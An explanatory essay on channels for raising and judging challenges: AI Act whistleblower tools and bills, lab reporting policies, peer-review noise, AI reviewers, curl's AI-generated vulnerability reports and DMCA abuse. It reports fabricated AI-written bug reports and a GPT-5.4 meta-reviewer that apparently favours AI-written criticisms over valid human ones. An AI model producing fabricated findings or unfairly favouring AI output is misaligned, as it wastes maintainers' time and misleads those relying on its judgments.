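The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language. Its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should tell whistleblowers what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

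When the European Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation, according to a Commission warning quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. That protection was due to start on 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive would begin to cover such reports.

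Outsiders must give a name and contact details to complain through either the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* or its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, which is for companies that build products on someone else's model. An ordinary user probably has little to fear from being identified, but a small company might fear losing access to the model its product depends on if the supplier found out who had complained.

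The AI Act also requires companies to report their own incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must tell national authorities about a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, normally within 15 days of learning about it. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office. METR (2026), a guide to these rules, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code of practice for such models, which covers incident tracking and reporting, and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Whistleblower protection makes it easier for employees to speak up, while reporting duties like these penalize the company for staying silent.

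### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, would set a lower threshold for protected reports than SB 53. It covers any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and a year later it was still in committee, according to BillTrack50. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

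An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and damages that include legal costs. Leaving the damages aside, the employee can expect to recover the lost pay only if they have at least an even chance of winning. Someone who lost $300,000 in pay and had a 30% chance of winning could expect to recover $180,000. The bill improves the odds by requiring employees to show only that their report contributed to the employer's decision.

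Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) go further in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. They would presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of their report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. They also want the bill to mention equity, because courts haven't settled whether compensation covers unvested shares, and immigration status, because some employees depend on a work visa.

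Their most serious objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The bill protects reports of such a failure, so an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The employer could then claim that almost any response was adequate. Staff at independent evaluation organisations often test models before release, and may see that a laboratory has misreported their results. Under the bill, they would probably have no claim against the laboratory because they don't work for it.

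### The laboratories' own policies

A company can promise to protect people who report concerns without waiting for a new law, but that promise may not be enforceable. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that standard American employment contracts usually let employers dismiss staff at will, whatever an internal policy promises.

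OpenAI's policy aims to give staff "accessible, safe, and low-friction ways" to raise concerns internally. For reports of misconduct, such as a false expense claim, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The section on AI safety concerns has no such deadlines. The compliance team consults experts, may refer the concern to senior leadership or a board committee, and tells the reporter when the review is over. The policy describes this review as a check on whether the right people are deciding with enough information, not a formal investigation. Deliberate breaches of OpenAI's safety rules count as misconduct, so the deadlines apply to reports of them, but not to an engineer's concern that a model is dangerous even though everyone followed the rules.

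Anthropic published a narrower whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Reports go to the executive in charge of those rules, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also gives users an email address for reporting safety problems.

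As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish them, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. A comparison in AIWI's *AI Companies* lists no laboratory that publishes how often staff use its channel or what happens to their reports, so outsiders can't tell whether staff trust the channels or whether they work.

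Reporting internally may also be riskier than going straight to a regulator. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, compared with 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator. They describe different populations, so the ratio is only a rough indication, but a higher risk for internal reporters makes sense because an employer can't punish a reporter it doesn't know about.

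Members of the public can also report AI failures to the AI Incident Database, whose editors work mainly from published news reports. Submitters rarely need protection because the story is already public. For the same reason, the database misses failures that only insiders know about, and its totals depend on both what journalists cover and how often AI causes harm.

### Malicious and trivial reports

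ASRS offers some reassurance to critics who worry that protected reporting will attract people with grudges or nothing important to report. According to AOPA, about 42% of ASRS reports don't involve infractions, so the people who filed them had no penalty to escape. Many of the others probably wanted immunity, but a pilot who reports an altitude mistake to avoid a suspension is still describing a real error.

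ASRS offers only limited reassurance about false reports, because it gives people little reason to lie about each other. NASA removes names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, so a false accusation against a colleague would achieve little. A report to a regulator about an AI company names the company and could lead to penalties, so a malicious reporter has more to gain.

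The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at companies listed on US stock markets, is a closer comparison. The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 retaliation complaints from employees. Gitau and colleagues note that many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company, so the dismissal rate isn't a measure of bad faith. Congress later changed the law to cover such people. A rule like OpenAI's, which withdraws protection from people who know their report is false, deters lying without discouraging people who might be honestly mistaken.

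Whether trivial reports are a problem depends on how many people can file them. A laboratory whose 5,000 employees each filed one report a year would receive 20 per working day, about a twentieth of what ASRS handled in 2017, and a small team could read them all. A channel open to every user of a popular chatbot could receive far more, but a laboratory that refused outside reports could miss real problems. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies were using its models without permission, including one of its most capable, Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

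## Peer review as a costly endorsement

Reporting channels are meant to make doubts easier to raise, whereas scientific publishing has focused more on making approval hard to get. An author submits a paper to a journal editor, who usually asks two or three specialists to write down what is wrong with it. The author answers the criticisms, often with new analyses, and the reviewers look again. The journal rejects the paper by default and publishes it only if the reviewers are persuaded.

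Large machine-learning conferences complete a version of this process in a few months. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, received 9,122 papers in 2021 and had more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers. Nearly every paper got at least three reviews. Authors had a week to reply, and the reviewers then discussed the paper. An "area chair" recommended a decision, and a more senior chair compared that recommendation with others. The conference accepted 25.6% of submissions.

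### What a second committee would have decided

The organisers tested how well all this work identifies the papers that deserve a place. They copied a random 10% of the papers and gave each copy to a separate committee, without telling either committee about the duplication (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). NeurIPS had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014.

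| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If the conference had repeated its review with a different committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. One committee's verdict still helps predict the other's. In 2021, a paper had a 49% chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. Some disagreements were narrow, and counting certain borderline recommendations as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

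Accepting fewer papers would have made the conference's decisions more arbitrary. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. The reviews apparently provided no useful information for choosing among the stronger papers.

Very few of the disagreements were about errors. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the paper had a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers for that reason, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The rest of the 203 split verdicts were presumably about how important or convincing the work was. So the experiment is a poor guide to how reliably reviewers catch mistakes, and it doesn't measure mistakes that both committees missed.

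Challenges were noisy too. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of reviewers flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Raising a flag took little effort, but reviewers were unsure what deserved one.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) traced what happened to 680 papers rejected from the 2014 conference, which they had organised. Rejected papers with higher review scores later received more citations, but scores didn't predict citations among accepted papers. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this is roughly the result one would want from a filter meant to prevent false acceptances.

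Having two committees review the same papers takes a lot of work, so conferences rarely do it. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate the noise in reviewing. Its two simulated committees of three reviewers each disagree about as often as the real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021.

### When papers and reviews became cheap to write

Peer review also relied on the effort of writing a paper, a barrier that conferences didn't have to impose. Language models have reduced that effort, though they didn't start the growth in submissions. NeurIPS submissions increased more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, before chatbots could help. By 2025 they had more than doubled again, to over 21,000. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an AI society, had 22,977 papers in its main track.

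Reviews now take less effort to write, too. Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, estimated that models entirely wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Detectors make mistakes and Pangram has a commercial interest, but there is other evidence that reviewers use AI. In a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, over half of reviewers had used AI tools while reviewing, some of them against the rules of the journal or conference.

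A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot and signs the result can endorse the paper without the effort that peer review normally requires. The area chair still receives three reviews with written reasons, and so may not notice. Some research has found that AI-assisted reviews come with higher scores, which would make false acceptances a particular problem.

ICLR and arXiv have responded with new rules. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for what the models wrote. In October 2025 arXiv, the website where most computer scientists post papers before review, stopped taking surveys and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It was getting hundreds of surveys a month, and said this was because language models had made it quick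 to write papers without new results.

The arXiv rule is a fairly pure example of asymmetric friction. arXiv used to release two kinds of paper by default, but now holds them until their authors show that they have passed peer review elsewhere. Its moderators therefore save time partly by sending authors to overloaded conferences, and an honest survey by an unknown author now has to wait for months.

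Some conferences have also officially used AI in peer review. ICLR 2025 ran a randomised trial, covering more than 20,000 reviews, of a model that read reviewers' drafts and suggested making vague comments more specific. AAAI-26 gave every main-track paper an AI review in addition to the human ones. Participants told the organisers they found the AI reviews useful and, on some points such as technical accuracy, preferred them to the human reviews.

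### Reviewing the reviewers

Whether authors like a review is a weak test of whether its criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists check criticisms one at a time. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals as they stood before peer review. The models could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each could make up to five criticisms.

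The researchers then also split the journals' own reviews into single criticisms, for a total of 2,960. Scientists from the relevant subfields judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had backed it up. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
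| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The first column gives the precision of challenges. All three models were less precise than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer is too large to explain by chance.

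That lead probably overstates the model's ability somewhat. A model limited to five points will leave out typos, whereas the human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine points each. The models, unlike the humans, were also told to support every criticism with quotations. Because the journals had published all 82 papers, the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that deserved rejection.

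The scientists' comments on the AI reviews describe 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps such material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. In another 46 comments, scientists objected to excessive demands, and in 37 they noted that something the AI called missing was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, faulted an air-pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gives the equation for the correction. Kim and colleagues think the models lose track of details when they read many long files.

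The models did best on tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading the submitted code, which one expert admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

Experts often disagreed about whether a criticism was correct. Two scientists independently judged each of 908 criticisms. At least one called the criticism incorrect in 165 cases, but both did in only 36. They agreed on how significant a criticism was only 60% of the time. The gap of a few percentage points between the models and the best human is small compared with this disagreement, as are the differences between the models. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

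### Choosing between research proposals

An AI reviewer that makes good criticisms may still be a bad judge of whether the work is worth doing. This matters for AI safety because laboratories hope to automate some of the research, and a person or a model then has to choose which ideas to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make the same choices as experienced safety researchers.

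Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions that the team had mostly worked out from real proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was an estimated 53% before discussion, and 68% afterwards among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal.

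Baig and colleagues then kept only the proposal pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. For 50 of the 92 pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those 50 was 83%.

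The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference on 60% of pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal followed it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the model used little reasoning and had no web search. More time might well raise both scores.

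For now, a laboratory that let a model choose between safety proposals would get choices that its own researchers agreed with only slightly more often than chance. Using the same model to list objections to each proposal is easier to defend, provided that a competent person reads the list.

### Who has to answer the objections

The 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging the criticisms, or about seven minutes for each one, counting those that two people judged. An AI review with four criticisms would take about half an hour to check. For a conference the size of AAAI-26, checking one such review per paper would take nearly 12,000 hours. Authors may work faster because they know their own papers, but they also have to write replies, and the area chair still has to decide who is right.

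When papers are rejected by default, bad objections mostly harm authors. Suppose that 16% of an AI reviewer's criticisms are wrong, about the average for the three models, and that the errors are independent. Slightly more than half of its reviews would then contain at least one wrong criticism. The same is true of the best human reviewers, who are more accurate but make more points. If an overworked area chair doesn't check the criticisms, each of those errors counts against a sound paper.

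Using an AI reviewer seems to reduce the work of writing and reading criticism, as long as it replaces a human reviewer and isn't added as a fourth. Kim and colleagues simulated this replacement for 53 papers, counting a criticism as useful if it was correct, significant, well supported and raised by nobody else on the panel. Three human reviewers produced 25.8 criticisms per paper, of which 3.9 were useful. Two humans and one AI produced the same number of useful criticisms, but authors had only 21.4 criticisms to read in total. The conference would also need a third fewer human reviews.

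Three AI reviewers produced only 1.8 useful criticisms per paper because they kept repeating each other. Criticisms from two different models matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans.

An editor could also use a model to do the checking. Kim and colleagues tested this with an AI "meta-reviewer", which judged the same criticisms as the scientists did. GPT-5.4 agreed with a scientist about correctness 82% of the time, not far below the 86% agreement between two scientists. But most criticisms are correct, so a judge that approved nearly all of them would also score well. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected. It also rejected 41 of the 743 that both accepted, usually because it treated an objection as fully answered when the paper answered only part of it.

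When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to filter the reviews from two humans and one AI, it removed more than half of the criticisms that failed one of the scientists' tests, but it also cut the useful ones from 3.9 to 2.2 per paper. An editor who mainly wants to save time might accept that, but a conference worried about false acceptances probably shouldn't, because the lost criticisms are the ones that no other reviewer made.

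GPT-5.4 also seemed to hold human reviewers to a stricter standard than AI reviewers. One human reviewer questioned a paper's reproducibility in broken English, beginning "no really", and the model dismissed the point as misdirected, though both scientists thought it was correct. The model accepted an AI reviewer's confident statement that a paper's method was mathematically impossible, even though the paper explains how the method avoids the problem.

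The evidence that GPT-5.4 is lenient towards AI reviewers is stronger than the evidence that it is harsh towards human ones. AI reviewers wrote 37% of the criticisms it judged, but 10 of the 13 wrong ones it accepted. Humans wrote the other 63%, and 29 of the 41 correct ones it dismissed (71%), a difference that could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues suspect that the model treats technical detail as a sign of accuracy. If so, a human reviewer with a valid but roughly worded doubt would have to spend longer polishing it, or ask a chatbot to write it, for the model to accept it.

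## When challenges arrive faster than they can be checked

A conference can recruit reviewers before its submission deadline, but the maintainers of an open-source program can't plan like that, because anyone may report a flaw at any time. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring files over the internet, changed how they handle such reports several times in 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use.

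People write most of curl's code, so most of its security reports challenge human work. But nearly all the reporters now use AI to find flaws, which makes curl an early example of a reporting channel where challenges take almost no effort to produce.

### Paying for reports

In April 2019 curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the project's own count, the programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. In its earlier years, more than 15% of reports were correct.

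In 2025, the share of curl security reports that identified a real vulnerability fell below 5%, as AI-written reports multiplied. The volume was still modest, at three or four reports a week for a security team of seven (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Someone usually replied within an hour, but checking whether a claim was true took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. At a rate of 5%, the team had to check 20 reports on average to find one real vulnerability, compared with six or seven before.

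False reports had also become harder to recognise. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, describes a May 2025 report of a supposed attack using HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugging session, but the session was fake and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

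He thought this was because writing a report used to take real effort, and AI had removed that effort. He tried several ways of discouraging careless reporters. A form asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. On February 4 Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but a few weeks later he reported a substantial drop and wondered whether the move to GitHub had caused part of it. GitHub lacked features the team relied on, such as private notes between team members and a way to publish rejected reports. On March 1 the project went back to HackerOne but did not resume payments.

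### Better reports, more work

Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, puts the confirmed share of reports from March onwards at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the AI-written reports began. Made-up bugs had practically disappeared, but the volume of reports was about double that of 2025, and the project was soon getting more than one a day.

This was harder on the team than the false reports had been. A false report needs no more work once it is rejected, but after confirming a true one, the team has to fix the vulnerability, find which versions it affects, write an advisory and get a *CVE*, the public identifier used to alert the software's users to update. The team would confirm about one vulnerability every six weeks at three and a half reports a week and 5% precision, but about one a week at seven reports a week and 15% precision.

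If assessing a report takes four hours and dealing with a confirmed vulnerability takes another 16, the curl team's workload would have been about 17 hours a week in 2025 and about 45 in 2026. If the share of valid reports had stayed at its 2025 level, the 2026 workload would have been only 34 hours a week. Adjudicators who only rule on challenges benefit when more challenges are right, but curl's adjudicators also fix the vulnerabilities they confirm.

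By June 12, eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities in curl were waiting for the next release. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, one of his weekly emails about the project, curl would publish more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous three years combined. Nearly all of the vulnerabilities were minor.

### Closing the channel for a month

The maintainers then took a break. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports, by email or any other route, from July 1 until August 3. Only customers with a paid support contract kept their access.

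They enjoyed it, and Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes almost no drawbacks. No emergency arose. One person sent a report to his private address, and he ignored it. Commercial users could have bought a support contract so they could still reach the team, but none did, so he concludes that they weren't worried.

The maintainers expected a backlog of reports when they reopened. A month at the earlier rate would have produced about 30, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, reported that only seven arrived in the first week. One of the seven described a real, minor vulnerability. Perhaps some reporters lost interest or spent July on other projects. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that hadn't paused, and those teams saw little slowdown.

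The lull had ended by early September, when the team again had a long queue. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, noted that most of it came from one company, Aisle, which sells AI tools for finding security flaws. Because a single sender can fill the queue, the number of reports in a given month is weak evidence about reporters in general.

### The serious flaw

On September 15, six weeks after the channel reopened, Anthropic reported a flaw that its new AI scanner had found. Stenberg (2026) explains in *A UAF turned RCE* that a malicious server could interrupt a file upload so that curl kept using memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run its own code on the user's machine.

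An attack would have been hard, because the upload had to be about the right size and the memory laid out in a particular way. Stenberg thought a crash was the most likely result. Even so, the team rated the flaw "high", the second most serious of its four levels. It confirmed the report within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks, and shipped the fix 29 days after the report, on October 14.

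If Anthropic had sent the same report on July 1, nobody would have opened it for 33 days. If the fix had then taken the same 29 days, users would have been exposed for more than twice as long after someone found the flaw. Attackers can use AI scanners too, and they can keep looking for flaws while the reporting form is closed.

The quiet July therefore took only a little luck, because serious flaws in curl are rare. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports only two earlier ones rated "high" since 2021. Three in nearly six years is about one every 23 months, or roughly a 4% chance of one in any given month. A month-long pause would usually pass without incident even if it were a bad policy. The monthly chance is probably higher now that scanners are better.

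A channel that accepted only serious reports would give reporters a reason to exaggerate, though it might seem a safer kind of pause. Reporters already exaggerated when curl paid according to severity, and Stenberg joked that this was why every report was labelled critical.

### Minor reports in public

In October the team received about ten new reports a day for several days. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, says he spent most of the week sorting, fixing and dismissing them, and that this prompted another change. From October 26, anyone who found a vulnerability of low or medium severity had to report it on curl's public issue tracker, and only high and critical reports would stay private.

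Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that handling minor vulnerabilities in public doesn't reduce the work each report requires. He hopes more people will share that work, since anyone can now comment on a claim, propose a fix or help write the advisory. Outsiders were already using AI to look for mistakes in curl's fixes as soon as the project published them, and now they can do so before a release.

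Attackers can read the tracker too, so they learn of a minor flaw as soon as someone reports it, and users may have to wait weeks for the release that fixes it. Stenberg accepts this risk for flaws that are "not terrible". He worries less that someone will mistakenly post a serious flaw in public, because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

The first big test came on November 5, when Anthropic's scanner, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

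| Verdict | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

For the last of these, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The findings had a precision of 91% as claims that something was wrong with curl, but only 11% as claims of a vulnerability. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought they applied the vulnerability label far too readily. The team had also begun to require more before accepting even a "low" rating, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with the roughly 15% from the spring.

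The public tracker made such cases easier to handle. The team can reclassify a claimed vulnerability as an ordinary bug by changing its label, and volunteers can then work on it. In the week described by Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, eight reports arrived and none was a vulnerability. By then a record number of people, more than 200, had contributed code that year. Stenberg thought the additional public issues gave newcomers more places to start, but he was also spending more of his own time reviewing their contributions.

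The high volume of reports continued into December. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, mentions 19 vulnerabilities due for publication with the next release and another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner, all of low severity. The team put off looking at the new batch until after the release.

### What else could explain the changes

curl's history looks a little like a series of experiments, since the project kept changing one channel and observing what happened. But other things changed at the same time, and there was no second curl that kept the old rules.

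| Change | What followed | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of payment, January 2026 | False reports almost vanished, total volume doubled | Better AI models, the move to GitHub and back |
| No reports accepted in July | Few reports in August, a long queue in September | Summer holidays, Aisle's scanning schedule |
| Minor reports public from October 26 | Eight reports in one November week, more volunteers | Normal ups and downs, contributors' own use of AI |

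The end of payment may not explain the improvement in quality, because AI tools were already finding real flaws while the bounty was running. In *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025), Stenberg wrote that AI-powered tools had discovered all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Two of that week's six reports were still obvious junk. Better models could have replaced the junk with real findings even if curl had continued to pay.

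HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports. In the year before curl's bounty ended, the number of reports it received rose sharply, while the numbers for Ruby, Node and Rails stayed roughly flat or fell slightly. Money alone doesn't explain the 2025 surge in reports to curl. Stenberg suspected that the bounty was a large part of the reason, but he couldn't say why curl suffered more than other projects that paid. curl is unusually well known, and finding a flaw in it brings prestige, which may have attracted people.

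Projects that don't pay for reports can be flooded too. Brockmeier mentions an audience member at Stenberg's talk whose project had never offered a bounty but had seen reports rise by 600%. By April 2026, members of 27 other projects, including Ruby, had told Stenberg that they were also getting more and better AI-assisted reports. He had asked on social media, where people with the problem were more likely to answer, so his poll doesn't measure how common it was. But the replies make it less plausible that something specific to curl's rules caused the second wave.

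AISLE (2026), in *AISLE Discovers 6 New CVEs in curl*, offers another explanation. In May, Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one vulnerability in curl, and AISLE says this set off a wave of research and a flood of reports. AISLE has an interest in this explanation because it found some of the flaws Mythos missed. The announcement may well have attracted more people, but the volume of reports had already doubled by April.

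curl's history shows that ending payment does not by itself keep a reporting channel manageable, because the volume of reports reached new highs without it. A high share of valid reports is not enough either, since the team was overloaded when its reports were at their best. Estimating how much any of the changes helped would require comparing many projects. For example, HackerOne could end payments at different times for projects chosen at random from those that volunteer.

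### Matching the remedy to the flood

*Dispute spam* means challenges so numerous and so weak that they use up the adjudicators' time. The false reports curl received in 2025 fit this description. The best remedy is to require something only a true report can supply, such as a small program that triggers the flaw when the team runs it. The team has to run the program, not just read it, because the fake HTTP/3 report also contained a convincing proof of concept.

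This requirement used to put off honest reporters, since writing the program was often the hardest part of their work. AI can now write it in a prompt or two if the flaw is real, so the burden on them is much smaller. Ending payments can also reduce dispute spam from people motivated by money. An entry fee might do the same, but Stenberg rejected the idea because it would be awkward to run internationally and would deter some people with real findings.

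These measures don't stop reports that are true but trivial. Anthropic's 45 findings came with programs to reproduce them, and nobody was paying for them. Many of the minor flaws that AI finds in curl require a strange combination of options that no real application is likely to use. Curl does misbehave in these cases, so the reports pass a test of whether they are true.

The team can't ignore these reports either. If the team refuses to assign a CVE to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal to the organisation that oversees the CVE system, and someone else may assign one. Stenberg has responded by rejecting more reports of flaws that couldn't hurt users. This carries some risk, because the team doesn't know how everyone uses curl, and attackers can sometimes combine several small flaws into a serious one.

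Trivial reports are also less of a burden when nobody has to answer them immediately. In September, Aisle sent curl a separate list of 160 bugs that it had found while looking for vulnerabilities. It didn't claim that any of them was a security problem. *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the team choosing which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline. Most were real bugs, and many came with a patch. If Aisle had filed them as vulnerabilities, the team would have had to assess each one urgently.

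The curl project now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time. This limit slows down only people who send many, and leaves a first challenge or contribution as easy as before. It would not have helped in the week when ten reports a day arrived if ten different people had sent them.

### Challenges meant to delay

Someone may also file a challenge because the delay helps them, whether or not they expect to win. People have little reason to do this with curl, because a false report wastes the maintainers' time but doesn't stop anyone from using the program.

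Stenberg recounts the closest case at curl in *a CVE dispute* (2026). A reporter had found a bug in how curl checks a website's certificate when the site's name starts with a dot. The team fixed the bug but didn't consider it a vulnerability, because such names aren't allowed in the internet's naming system. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that handles these disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons that month and again in May and June, and got much the same answer each time. It ruled in curl's favour on June 24, after 134 days.

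Nothing indicates that the reporter acted in bad faith, and the appeal delayed neither the fix nor anyone's use of curl. But it shows how a dispute can repeatedly return to an adjudicator who has already ruled on it. MITRE could have avoided two of the three requests by keeping the first answer on file.

Copyright law gives people a much better reason to file false challenges. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, a copyright owner can notify a website that something on it infringes their rights. The website is protected from liability if it removes the material promptly, so it has good reason to do so before checking the claim. If the person who posted the material sends a counter-notice, the website normally restores it after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner sues. A false notice can therefore keep a competitor's product video offline for two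 weeks or more, even if the video infringes nothing and the competitor responds at once.

Many faulty copyright notices are probably careless mistakes. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search by automated systems. About 4% targeted material that clearly wasn't the copyrighted work in question, and about 28% raised some doubt about their validity. The researchers couldn't tell from a notice what its sender intended.

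Some cases look deliberate. In November 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices. According to Google, the notices targeted more than 117,000 web addresses and were meant to remove competitors from its search results. Each notice took little effort to send, and the sender benefited as soon as Google acted on it.

Requiring proof that a claim is plausible wouldn't stop someone like this, who can invent a copyrighted work as easily as a complaint. It would work better to reduce what they gain from the delay. A website could restore material as soon as it receives a credible counter-notice, or leave material up while it checks notices from senders with a poor record. The law also makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages, but the victim has to find them, sue, and prove they knew the notice was false.

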